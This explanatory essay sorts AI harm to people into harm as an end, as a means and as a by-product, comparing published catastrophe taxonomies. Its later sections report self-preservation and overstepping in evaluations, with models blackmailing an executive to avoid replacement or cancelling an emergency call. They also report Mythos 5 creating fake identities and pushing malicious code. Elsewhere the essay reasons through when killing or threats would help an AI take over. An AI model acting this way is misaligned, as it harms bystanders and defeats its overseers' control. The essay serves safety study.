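# Harm as an end, as a means and as a by-product in AI catastrophe scenarios

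## What does it mean for an AI to harm people as an end, as a means or as a by-product?

An artificial intelligence (AI) that causes a catastrophe might harm people for any of three reasons. The harm is terminal if harming people is itself one of the AI's goals, and instrumental if it helps the AI achieve some other goal. It is incidental, also called by-product harm, if it is a side effect of the AI pursuing something else and the AI doesn't care enough to prevent it.

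The differences matter because they change what would stop the AI. If it attacks people only because they can switch it off, it has no reason to attack once they lose that ability or it no longer minds being switched off. An AI that wants people dead would still have a reason to attack in both cases.

### Goals and misalignment

An agent's final goals are what it values for its own sake. Its instrumental goals are what it wants because it helps achieve something else. Most people want a salary as a means and their children's happiness as an end. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, counts an AI as an agent, very roughly, if it has goals and beliefs about the outside world and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. An AI can want something in this sense without feeling anything about it.

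A misaligned AI is one whose goals or behaviour depart from what its developers intended. Taken literally, this includes some harmless cases, such as a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, an example from Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Thorstad also gives examples of how misalignment can arise without malice. Developers sometimes reward the wrong thing. One agent, whose reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. In other cases, the agent does well in training but has learned a different goal. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys came to pursue keys for their own sake, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

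The paperclip maximizer is the stock example of a dangerous misaligned AI. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field) whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that goal, and it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom thought well-meaning programmers could produce such an AI by making one big mistake in designing its goals.

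According to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build a paperclip-maximizing AI and because paperclips stir little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The entry traces the idea to a mailing-list post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. It also reports that many readers took the example to be about an AI that somebody had told to make paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an AI whose makers gave it some other goal, but whose internal workings settled on something that looks arbitrary to humans, such as tiny molecular squiggles. The difference matters little for sorting harms, because on both readings harming people is not the AI's goal.

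### The orthogonality thesis

The paperclip maximizer combines great intelligence with a goal most people would call stupid. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which can serve any end, including counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi forever. He allows that there may be objective moral facts, and even that anyone who fully grasped them would feel moved to act on them, but an AI could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to grasp them. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist both as theoretical constructions and as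 physically possible machines.

The thesis is about which AIs could exist, not which goals training will tend to produce. An AI that loves people and one that hates them are both possible under the thesis, just as the paperclip maximizer is.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects that the thesis does not apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge when they learn from human writing, and that these values let them focus on what is relevant. Without such values, an intelligence would have far too many possibilities to search through, a difficulty known as the frame problem. This is a good reason to expect language models to have more humanlike goals than a paperclip maximizer, but it seems weaker as a refutation of the thesis. An AI may well need to know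 what people care about in order to plan competently among them, yet it could know this and still give it little weight, as a con artist does.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can run its trials faster. In a small, informal check, Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which refused and gave the obvious moral reasons. The answer is decent evidence that the model understands what is wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence about what a more powerful system would do. Thorstad grants that agents with misaligned goals may have incentives to deceive people about those goals.

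### Instrumental convergence

An AI's odd goal of making paperclips would hardly matter if it kept to one factory. The main reason to doubt that it would is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same means. Bostrom's list of such means includes survival, keeping one's present goals, improving one's thinking and technology, and controlling more resources. A paperclip maximizer makes nothing if it is switched off, and can make more paperclips if it has more metal. Bostrom points out in a footnote that people are relevant to such an agent in two ways: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

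Researchers disagree about how much they can predict from instrumental convergence. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help with most goals, that most intelligent agents will therefore pursue it, and the much stronger claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He observes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

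Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that power is a convergent goal. He represents ignorance about an AI's final goals by supposing that a random process assigns a value to each possible outcome, with no outcome favoured in advance, and then asks what most of the resulting agents would do. He concludes that there is some truth in the idea, but often nobody can rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without already knowing what the agent wants, and then the idea predicts little. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Catastrophe scenarios are mostly about such agents, so the limitation is less reassuring than it first sounds.

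### One poisoned river, three explanations

Suppose an AI is expanding a region's power plants, and in the course of this it poisons the river from which a town drinks.

In one version of the story, the AI wants the townspeople dead, and the building work gives it an opportunity. This is terminal harm, which an AI causes because it values the harm itself. The motive is terminal hostility, a final preference for harming people or frustrating their wishes.

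In another version, the AI poisons the townspeople to stop them from shutting it down. This is instrumental harm, in which an AI harms people because doing so, or the result of doing so, helps it reach another goal. That goal may be admirable, as when Russell's cancer researcher harms people in pursuit of a cure.

Or the plants produce contaminated coolant, which drains into the river because it is close. This harm is incidental, meaning that it follows from the AI's pursuit of a goal but is neither wanted by the AI nor useful to it.

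The poison and the deaths are the same in each case, but the cases differ in how the AI would have judged things if circumstances had been different. Two thought experiments show this difference.

One test, which can be called the removal test, takes away the harm and keeps the rest of the plan the same. If every resident had secretly taken an antidote, the poison would flow as before but nobody would fall ill. The hostile AI would count its plan as worse, because the plants would still be getting built but the people it wanted dead would be alive. The AI that feared a shutdown would count its plan as failed, because the residents could still reach the switch. The AI that needed to get rid of coolant would see no difference.

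The other is the satisfied-goals test. Suppose the AI's other goals are already met, so that the region has every power plant the AI could want and nobody can ever take them away. The hostile AI would still want the river poisoned, but the others would have no reason to. We have to suppose that the goals are completely and permanently met, because a goal that looks finished may not be. Bostrom notes that an AI with the goal of making just 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources indefinitely to keep checking that it had made 32.

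### The same thing as a formula

Write the AI's overall preferences as

U = G + wH

where U is what the AI tries to make as large as possible, G is how well its other goal is going, H is human welfare, and w is the weight it puts on human welfare. Terminal hostility is w below zero. Indifference, which means giving human welfare no weight for or against, is w equal to zero. (Some AIs might have final goals about people that this formula misses, such as a wish that people express approval whether or not they are well.)

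If poisoning the river raises G by g and lowers H by h, the AI's total changes by g − wh. The AI therefore poisons the river whenever g is larger than wh.

In an invented example, G is measured in power plants and H in lives, so w is the number of plants the AI would give up to save one life. The poisoning kills 10,000 people, and the AI would have to give up one plant to pipe the coolant somewhere safe.

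- At w = 0 the deaths count for nothing, and the AI drains the coolant into the river to save its one plant. It would do the same to save a hundredth of a plant.
- At w = 0.00001 the AI does care about people, a little. But 10,000 deaths weigh only as much as a tenth of a plant, and it still drains the coolant into the river.
- At w = 0.001 the deaths weigh as much as ten plants, and the AI pays for the pipe.
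- At w = −0.001 the deaths are worth ten plants to the AI. It would poison the river even if doing so cost it nine.

Only a hostile AI, meaning one with w below zero, is willing to give up some of G to hurt someone.

Suppose the residents can shut the AI down, and that it would then lose a hundred future plants. The AI with w = 0.001, which cared enough about the residents to pay for the pipe, now poisons them on purpose, because a hundred plants outweigh ten. So both instrumental and incidental harm can occur when w is zero or when it is positive but small. How small w must be for the AI to be dangerous depends on what the AI stands to gain.

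The value of w therefore can't separate instrumental harm from incidental harm, which differ in where g comes from. With the shutdown, the AI gains through the deaths. With the coolant, it gains through the cheap drain and the deaths contribute nothing, so the antidote ruins only the shutdown plan. (If w is slightly positive, the AI with coolant to dump would slightly prefer that people had the antidote.) The satisfied-goals test holds G fixed at its best possible value, which leaves the AI only wH to care about, so it still wants the harm only if w is negative.

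Thorstad names two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough to worry about, and both fit here. In catastrophic underweighting, an AI gives far too little disvalue to some kinds of human disempowerment, so w is too low. In rapid swamping, an AI values some other goal so strongly that achievable amounts of it outweigh the disempowerment of humanity, so g is too large. Neither requires w to be negative. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reason to expect either kind.

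### Hatred and indifference

The best-known early statement of the contrast between hatred and indifference is in Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008): "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..." He was describing an AI that could rearrange all the matter in the solar system, so that people would survive only if it took their survival into account. In 2016 he put the point in economic terms to the economist Bryan Caplan, arguing that a paperclip maximizer would make fewer paperclips if it left people alive. Caplan agreed with this point but was not alarmed, partly because he saw no good reason to expect AIs to become vastly more capable in a short time.

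In the formula, Yudkowsky's sentence describes an AI with w = 0. An AI that takes people apart for their atoms gains something from it, so the harm is instrumental on the definition above, though moral philosophers argue over cases much like it. People often quote the sentence as a description of incidental harm. Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, described the incidental version on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if AIs don't care about people and put the world's resources to their own uses, people tend to die as a side effect. An AI of that kind takes the farmland or sunlight that people need, and has no use for their atoms.

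How much an AI would give up by sparing people may differ between harm as a means and harm as a by-product. A commenter on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that killing humans would gain an AI something like a billionth to a trillionth more resources. If that is right, even a tiny positive w could be enough to protect people from an AI that would otherwise kill them for their atoms. The commenter still thought billions of deaths were about as likely as not if AIs took over. One danger was that an AI developing as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat and kill a great many people incidentally. The commenter guessed that keeping the Earth liveable would delay the AI by something closer to a month than a year.

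A single catastrophe can contain more than one kind of harm. Suppose the AI first lets coolant into the river because it is close. People fall ill and die, and some of the sick work out why and start organising to shut the plants. The AI notices that sick people organise badly, so it opens the valve further. The early deaths are a by-product and the later ones are a means, even though the pipe, the poison and w have not changed.

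## How do published classifications of AI catastrophe draw the line?

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 published classifications of AI risk. People who classify catastrophes usually want to know who would be responsible or which precautions would help, so they tend to ask whether anyone intended the harm. The answer depends on whether they count harm as intended in two awkward cases: when an AI kills people as a means to something else, and when it does not want to kill anyone but knows that its plan will.

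### Classifications that leave out motive

Some classifications don't use motive at all. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger describe several dozen ways AI could cause human extinction or the end of civilisation. They sort these by how powerful the AI is, which gives a rough idea of how long people have to prepare, and by whose agency is involved, such as that of a careless programmer, a terrorist, the AI itself or several AIs at war.

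Turchin and Denkenberger's list includes all three kinds of harm. The harm is instrumental if an AI that has just escaped from its developers kills everyone so that nobody can hunt it down or build a rival, or to make the world more predictable because it understands human psychology badly. It is also instrumental if the AI needs some people alive and enslaves them by infecting their brains with a virus. The harm is incidental if a far more powerful AI that has lost interest in the Earth builds a shell of solar collectors around the sun and leaves the planet in the shade. It is terminal if a hacker creates an AI with the goal of killing or torturing everyone. Turchin and Denkenberger put this evil AI in their column for AIs aligned with malevolent humans, so its hostility comes from a person.

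Turchin and Denkenberger write that if people attacked the solar collectors, the AI would stop being indifferent and would probably sterilise the Earth. But as with the poisoned river, this could happen without any change in its final goals.

They have a good reason for sorting by power. They expect a paperclip maximizer, an AI that maximizes smiles and a truly benevolent AI to behave almost alike early on, because each must survive and gain power before it can do much about its final goal. They allow that the benevolent AI might choose a gentler route, but only if this didn't endanger its eventual success. That condition seems too strict, because an AI that put enough weight on human lives would accept some risk of failure to avoid killing people.

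Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a much shorter list. According to the EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode*, he distinguishes three ways in which a project to build a superintelligence could end in existential catastrophe:

- In perverse instantiation, the AI achieves its goal in a way that its programmers didn't intend.
- In infrastructure profusion, it turns large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for some goal, and so prevents humanity from realising its long-term potential.
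- In mind crime, it mistreats computational processes that matter morally, such as simulated people who can suffer.

An AI could do any of these without wanting anyone harmed. Infrastructure profusion can harm people as a means or as a by-product, since the AI might take people apart for their material or build over their farmland. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of a "Riemann hypothesis catastrophe", in which an AI working on that mathematical problem converts everything within reach into computers. This counts as infrastructure profusion whether or not the AI uses human bodies as material.

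### Whose intent to kill?

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify only omnicides, which they define as the killing of all or almost all humans. Their decision tree first separates unintentional omnicides from those with an intent to kill behind them. It then divides the intentional ones by whether the intent was a state's, another institution's, an individual's or an AI's. Every omnicide fits at least one of these five categories. To prevent overlap, they suggest putting each scenario in the earliest category that fits, so a scenario is classified under AI intent only if no human intent lay behind the deaths.

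Critch and Tsimerman call an omnicide intentional even if only some of the deaths were intended, as when a government starts a war to kill its enemies and the war goes on to kill almost everybody. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent. As they describe it, if an intentional murder kills a great many other people as collateral damage, the law treats the whole killing as mass murder.

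Under this rule, by-product deaths can count as intended. Suppose the AI in the river example poisons the water to kill ten engineers who know how to switch it off, and 10,000 other people drink from the same river. If those 10,010 people were all of humanity, Critch and Tsimerman would count every death as part of an intentional omnicide. By the removal test, the AI needs only the engineers' deaths, because it would lose nothing if everyone else had the antidote.

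Their story of an intentional omnicide by AI involves no hatred. Society bars general-purpose AI systems from affecting people without consent, but lets narrower systems operate freely. One of these, a social media AI, realises that people could shut it off, or could die in a disaster and stop supplying its electricity. It bribes an employee of an AI company for a copy of a more general system, and the two AIs take control of the internet and many of the world's robots. A war between people who accept their rule and people who reject it kills a large part of humanity. The survivors live pleasantly until the AIs have a robot economy that can run without people. The AIs then harvest living things, including humans, as building material and fuel for new carbon-based AI systems.

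The deaths in the war help the AIs take power, and the survivors' bodies supply material, so both harms are instrumental. The AI that set off these events mainly wanted to stay switched on. Across the five stories, humans come closest to causing terminal harm. In the story about individuals, some of those who want to kill everyone are seeking justice for past genocides, and others enjoy the feeling of power.

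In the unintentional omnicide, robots gain legal rights and take over most jobs and political offices. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food on it, and most people starve. Along the way some humans rebel, and the machines kill them "as pests". Those killings are surely intentional, but Critch and Tsimerman can presumably still call the omnicide unintentional because the killings don't cause the deaths of the rest of humanity.

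Critch and Tsimerman wanted to answer people who hear that AI could cause human extinction and ask how. Putting harm as a means and harm as an end in one category suits that purpose. It also suits anyone who has to respond to an attack. A government that catches an AI preparing to kill people must stop it, whether the deaths are the AI's goal or a means to something else.

Grouping harm as an end with harm as a means is less helpful for judging what AIs are likely to want. Evidence that an AI would kill to avoid a shutdown counts as evidence that intentional omnicide by AI is possible, and readers who take that phrase to imply hatred will overestimate the evidence for hatred.

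### Suffering that is useful to someone

Instrumental harm is harder to place in Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*. S-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, several orders of magnitude beyond all current suffering. Baumann divides them into three types:

- Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way to achieve a goal causes a lot of suffering that nobody is actively trying to cause.
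- Agential s-risks arise when an agent actively wants to cause harm, for example out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge.
- Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. The example is wild animals suffering on many planets. (If humans had spread the animals there, Baumann would call the suffering incidental.)

He says that the agents behind incidental s-risks are either indifferent to the suffering or would prefer to avoid it but won't make the sacrifices needed to do so. In the formula U = G + wH, w is zero for the indifferent agents and slightly above zero for the others.

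Baumann divides instrumental harms between two of his types, incidental and agential. An AI might run huge numbers of simulations of conscious beings to learn about human psychology or to predict what other agents will do. He describes the suffering in these simulations as instrumental for gaining information, and classifies it as incidental. He classifies threats as agential, even though an agent that threatens to bring about terrible suffering in a war may only want the other side to give in.

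Under the removal test, the suffering of simulated people is a by-product if the AI would learn just as much from simulated people who felt nothing. LessWrong's entry on mind crime describes a case like this, in which an AI's need to predict humans accurately leads it to run computations that are unusually likely to be persons. If the AI is studying how people behave in agony, the suffering is a means, because the AI needs it for the study.

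DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses Baumann's three types but counts more instrumental harm as agential. Its agential s-risks include risks from AIs that have creating suffering as an intrinsic or instrumental goal. It still lists scientific experiments and simulations as incidental, alongside slavery, although research that creates suffering in order to study it would fit both descriptions.

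Grouping useful experiments with by-products is still partly justified, because in both cases an easy way of getting the same result without the suffering would remove the reason for causing it. A sadist would still have a reason, because the suffering is what the sadist wants.

### Harm that somebody sees coming

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, give foreseen side effects a category of their own. They ask a series of questions about the people who create an AI technology:

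1. Is there a unified group that is primarily accountable for it? If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the impact was bigger than expected.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it was worse than expected.
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? If not, they showed willful indifference.
5. Were they acting for a state? This separates state weaponization from criminal weaponization.

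Willful indifference covers creators who foresee harm as a side effect of seeking profit or influence and let it happen. Critch and Russell chose their questions to help people find emerging risks and decide on policies. They point out that a classification can cover every case without being useful, such as one that sorts disasters by whether they fall on a prime-numbered day of the month.

Because the questions are about the creators, the AI's own reasons don't affect the answers. In the story that illustrates willful indifference, a company uses an automated system to test changes to its products. The system learns to attract users by getting them to create problems for each other that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company carries on because it is making a lot of money. The case counts as indifference because the managers aren't trying to hurt anyone.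 The system, however, uses the harm as a means of gaining users, and its strategy would fail without it.

Slattery and colleagues code each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the AI's deployment. They count a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and as unintentional if it is unexpected. An AI that expects its coolant to kill a town therefore causes intentional harm, even if the deaths do not help it achieve its goal.

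Slattery and colleagues attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and coded 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. These figures reflect what people have written about and don't measure how likely the risks are. The team hasn't tested whether independent readers would code the risks the same way. The 35% coded as intentional also doesn't show how many writers expect AIs to be hostile, because hatred, self-defence and foreseen pollution all count as intent.

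*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) draws a similar line based on what the AI knows. It defines misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. If the AI doesn't know, the harm is a mistake. In the paper's example, an AI running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

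"Knowing" has a very broad meaning here. An AI counts as knowing if it causes the harm for a reason that it could in principle predict, so the reason must be present in the AI or its training process. The AI need not be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a tool that reads information from a model's internal activity, to detect it. By contrast, an AI that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral.

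Shah and colleagues' other two categories are misuse, which is harm that a user deliberately gets the AI to cause, and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that no human or AI intends and that build up over a long time, often through the interaction of many people, organisations and AIs. They say the four categories overlap and don't cover everything, because the aim was to group harms that call for similar precautions.

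Counting foreseen by-products as misalignment fits that aim. Overseers can ask an AI to describe the main side effects of its plan. If it knows of any, it must either disclose or hide them, and Shah and colleagues expect a decision to hide them to show up in its internal processing. Asking won't help if the AI has designed a new compound without realising how destructive it is.

They also describe the misaligned AI as an adversary. Treating it as a possible adversary is sensible even when it just has coolant to get rid of and bears no ill will toward the town or anyone else, because it has a reason to deceive its overseers if it expects them to veto the plan.

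### The poisoned river in four schemes

The river example now needs a fourth version, because an AI might drain its coolant into the river with or without knowing that people will drink it. Critch and Tsimerman deal only with the killing of almost everyone, and Baumann only with astronomical suffering. Leaving scale aside, and supposing that the developers wanted none of the harm, the schemes give these verdicts:

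| What the AI does | Three-way split | Critch and Tsimerman | Baumann | Slattery and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons people because it wants them dead | Terminal | Intentional | Agential | Intentional | Misalignment |
| Poisons people to prevent a shutdown | Instrumental | Intentional | Unclear | Intentional | Misalignment |
| Drains coolant, knowing people will die | Incidental | Unintentional | Incidental | Intentional | Misalignment |
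| Drains coolant, unaware of the danger | Incidental | Unintentional | Incidental | Unintentional | Mistake |

None of the four schemes clearly separates the AI whose goal is to kill people from the AI that attacks them to avoid being shut down. Baumann's comes closest, though the second AI is hard to place in it. That AI isn't trying to cause suffering for its own sake, which suggests an incidental risk, but it attacks people deliberately, much like the side that makes threats in his example of war.

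The sharpest disagreement is about the AI that knows its coolant will kill people. For Critch and Tsimerman and for Baumann, what matters is that it isn't trying to hurt anyone. For Slattery and colleagues and for Shah and colleagues, what matters is that it expected the deaths or knew about them. (Criminal law has its own grades for people who foresee a result without aiming at it.)

Counting foreseen by-products as intended is useful for assigning blame, since the AI could have acted on what it knew. Distinguishing them from intended harms is more useful for predicting what the AI will do next. If somebody offers to pipe the coolant away for free, the AI that poisons the river only as a by-product has no reason to continue. The AI trying to avoid a shutdown would turn the offer down, or accept it and find another way to poison the town.

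The three-way split also has a gap, because its last row, incidental harm, covers both AIs that care a great deal about people and AIs that don't care at all. Either kind could drain coolant into the river without knowing that anyone drinks from it, but only the AI that cares would stop if someone told it about the town.

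## When would harming people be useful to an AI?

An AI that poisons a town to avoid being shut down won't stop when told that it is hurting people, because its plan depends on making them ill. But it only has a reason to poison them if it has no harmless option that works as well. If it could make itself just as safe by moving to a computer that the residents can't reach, it would gain nothing from the poison. The g in the formula is therefore how much better the harmful plan serves the AI than the best harmless one, which may be much less than what the AI would lose in a shutdown.

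An AI has a reason to harm people as a means when they have something it needs or can do something it wants to prevent, and harming them works better than any gentler option.

### People who can interfere

The most obvious reason for an AI to kill people is that they can switch it off. Killing them would protect the AI only if nobody else stepped in and it could keep running without them. Today's AI systems run in data centres that people repair and supply with power, so an AI that killed its operators might soon stop running.

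An AI that people can no longer shut down might still harm them to stop them from building a rival. People who have built one very powerful AI could build another with different goals, and the second could compete with the first even though its makers could not. This motive applies only while people have the chips and the freedom to build another AI, so an AI that could confiscate the chips would have less to gain from killing the engineers.

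Killing could also help with an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over human affairs. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, says that mass killing could make a takeover more likely to succeed, or help the AIs stay in power afterwards if their control is incomplete and the survivors still pose a slight threat. It adds that failed attempts could kill many people too, and that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from something like a pandemic.

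### Why a weaker AI may have more reason to kill

Redwood Research thinks a takeover is more likely to kill a large share of people if the AIs are less powerful, because they would find it harder to make sure of winning without killing. A small extension of the formula makes the point exact. Let V be what the AI gains by winning, p its chance of winning if it spares people, and q its chance if it kills them. It kills if

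(q − p)V > wh

where h is now the number of lives lost and w is the weight on each.

In a hypothetical example, winning would let an AI build a billion extra power plants, and the violent plan would kill a billion people. If w is 0.001, the AI would count those deaths as equivalent to losing a million plants.

- A weaker AI has a 60% chance of winning if it spares people and a 90% chance if it kills them. Killing gains it 300 million plants on average, so it kills.
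- A much stronger AI has a 99.99% chance if it spares people and a 99.999% chance if it kills them. Killing gains it only 90,000 plants, so it spares them.

Both AIs care about people equally, and both try to take over. The stronger AI's strength makes people safer here only because w is above zero. If w were zero, it would kill a billion people to get its 90,000 plants, or even a single plant.

An AI with no hope of winning has no such reason to kill, because q is as close to zero as p. An attack might even hurt its prospects by alerting everyone. The incentive is probably greatest for AIs that could win but could also easily lose.

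Redwood Research argues that if AIs cared even slightly about people, that might be enough for people to survive the AIs' later industrial expansion, but it would do little to prevent killings that help the AIs take over.

Killing people would sometimes make an AI less likely to win. Redwood Research mentions that an AI might want to keep human allies for a transitional period. Allies can own property, sign contracts and repair machines, and many of them would presumably desert an AI that had started killing other people. The AIs in Critch and Tsimerman's story spare the survivors only until robots can replace them.

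### Threats

An AI can benefit from threatening harm even if it never carries out the threat. A threat works if the victim controls something the AI wants and believes the AI will cause harm if they refuse but not if they comply. An AI that already has everything its victims could give it would gain nothing by threatening them.

Carrying out a threat often gains nothing once the victim has refused. If an AI threatens to poison a river unless the town hands over a power plant, and the town refuses, poisoning the river won't get the AI the plant. The AI would have a reason to go ahead if other towns were watching and it planned to threaten them next. It might also have made the threat believable by setting up the poisoning in advance so that the AI could no longer stop it.

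An AI could threaten helpless people to get something from a powerful party who cares about them. It might make the threat itself or take payment to carry out somebody else's. Redwood Research considers this unlikely, but expects the results to be worse than death. This is one of the few instrumental reasons an AI with complete power over people might still have to hurt them. It requires another party with something to offer, which could be another AI or, more speculatively, aliens.

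### People as labour and as test subjects

Forced labour would mainly be useful to an AI that doesn't have enough robots and is either short of money or wants work that nobody would agree to do. An AI with money could hire workers who know nothing of its aims, and willing workers need less guarding. Cheap robots would remove the reason to enslave people and one of the reasons to keep them alive.

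An AI might experiment on people if it needed facts about human bodies or minds that it couldn't get from volunteers, animals or simulations. The AI in Russell's cancer example also has to work quickly, and could wait for volunteers if it had more time. A more capable AI might predict the results without running any trials, so here too greater ability could make the harm less useful.

### What models did when they faced replacement

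In *Agentic misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic tested whether 16 language models from several companies, including its own Claude models, would harm people to protect themselves or their goals. Each model played Alex, an AI that read and sent emails for a fictional company and had instructions to serve American interests. Alex learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle was having an affair, and that he would wipe Alex that afternoon and replace it with a system that had a different agenda. The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail looked like the only way to stop him.

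In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 80% and DeepSeek-R1 79%. GPT-4o did so 15% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick never did with this wording.

The researchers then varied what the models had to gain:

- With a threat of replacement but no assigned goal, and a replacement that shared the model's priorities, Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs. GPT-4.1 dropped from 80% to about zero.
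- With a clash of goals but a guarantee against replacement, every model leaked secret documents to a rival company at least sometimes. The rates ran from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three other models.
- With neither, no model blackmailed anyone, and Llama 4 Maverick leaked documents in a single run out of 100.

The last of these conditions is a rough version of the satisfied-goals test. A model that wanted to hurt Kyle as an end in itself could still have used the emails about his affair, but none of the models did. This is decent evidence that the harm in the other conditions was instrumental. Anthropic also reports that models preferred ethical methods when they had any, as one would expect if the usefulness of harm depends on the alternatives.

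Some of the models did not try to bargain. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 told Kyle's wife about the affair to try to cause a crisis at home that would keep him from carrying out the wipe.

A more extreme version left Kyle trapped in a server room with lethal levels of oxygen and heat. The model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services, though it was instructed to do so only for false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the call in 94% of runs, Opus 4 in 65%, GPT-4.5 in 7% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. Anthropic left out any model that cancelled the call more than 1% of the time when it had nothing to gain from Kyle's death. This was a sensible way to exclude models that had misunderstood the scenario, but it would also have removed a hostile model, so these figures can't count as evidence against hostility.

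The percentages are unreliable as forecasts for several reasons. Anthropic had repeatedly revised the scenarios to make two of its own models misbehave. It gave the models a choice between failure and harm, and it presented the affair and the wipe so close together that the placement might have prompted a model to connect them. The company called the lethal scenario extremely contrived and knew of no such behaviour in real use.

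It is less likely that the models were just playing along with an obvious test. When Anthropic told Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said it was in a test. Instructions not to endanger people or use their private lives as leverage lowered its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

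Newer models have done better on some tests and worse on others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, published in April 2026, its researchers Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. They varied conditions such as whether the model faced replacement, and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. By the end of July 2026, AISI had a much worse result.

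### The Mythos 5 incident

The UK AISI asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on and some safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

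Mythos 5 had a hard task and had found no other way in. Unlike Alex, it was not trying to stop anyone from replacing it. The deception was a means to the data, since the plan would fail if the maintainer saw through it. The plan didn't require the maintainer to lose any work or money, so such losses would have been closer to a by-product.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. If it believed this, the attack is weak evidence of its willingness to harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by replaying the run from just before the attack. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, saying that the maintainer was a real person with no part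 in the exercise and that the internet was real. A simulator with no internet access supplied everything the model then saw, so the replays put nobody at risk.

Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 went on to prepare or attempt an attack in all 25 runs. But when the researchers asked it directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack would harm real people and was out of bounds.

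The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which Järviniemi and colleagues find concerning. The fall from 25 to 3 is just as interesting, because a flat prohibition changed the model's behaviour far more than being told that a real person would suffer. At least in the middle of a task, Mythos 5 acted as if it gave a lot of weight to orders and very little to the maintainer.

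Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the job. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that the project must be a plant because it contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary confusion would probably have produced some mistakes in the other direction.

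Under the formula, an AI can do harm because w, the weight it puts on people's welfare, is too low, or because it persuades itself that nobody will get hurt and so sets h to zero. The second kind of AI could have a reasonably high w and still be dangerous whenever harm would be useful.

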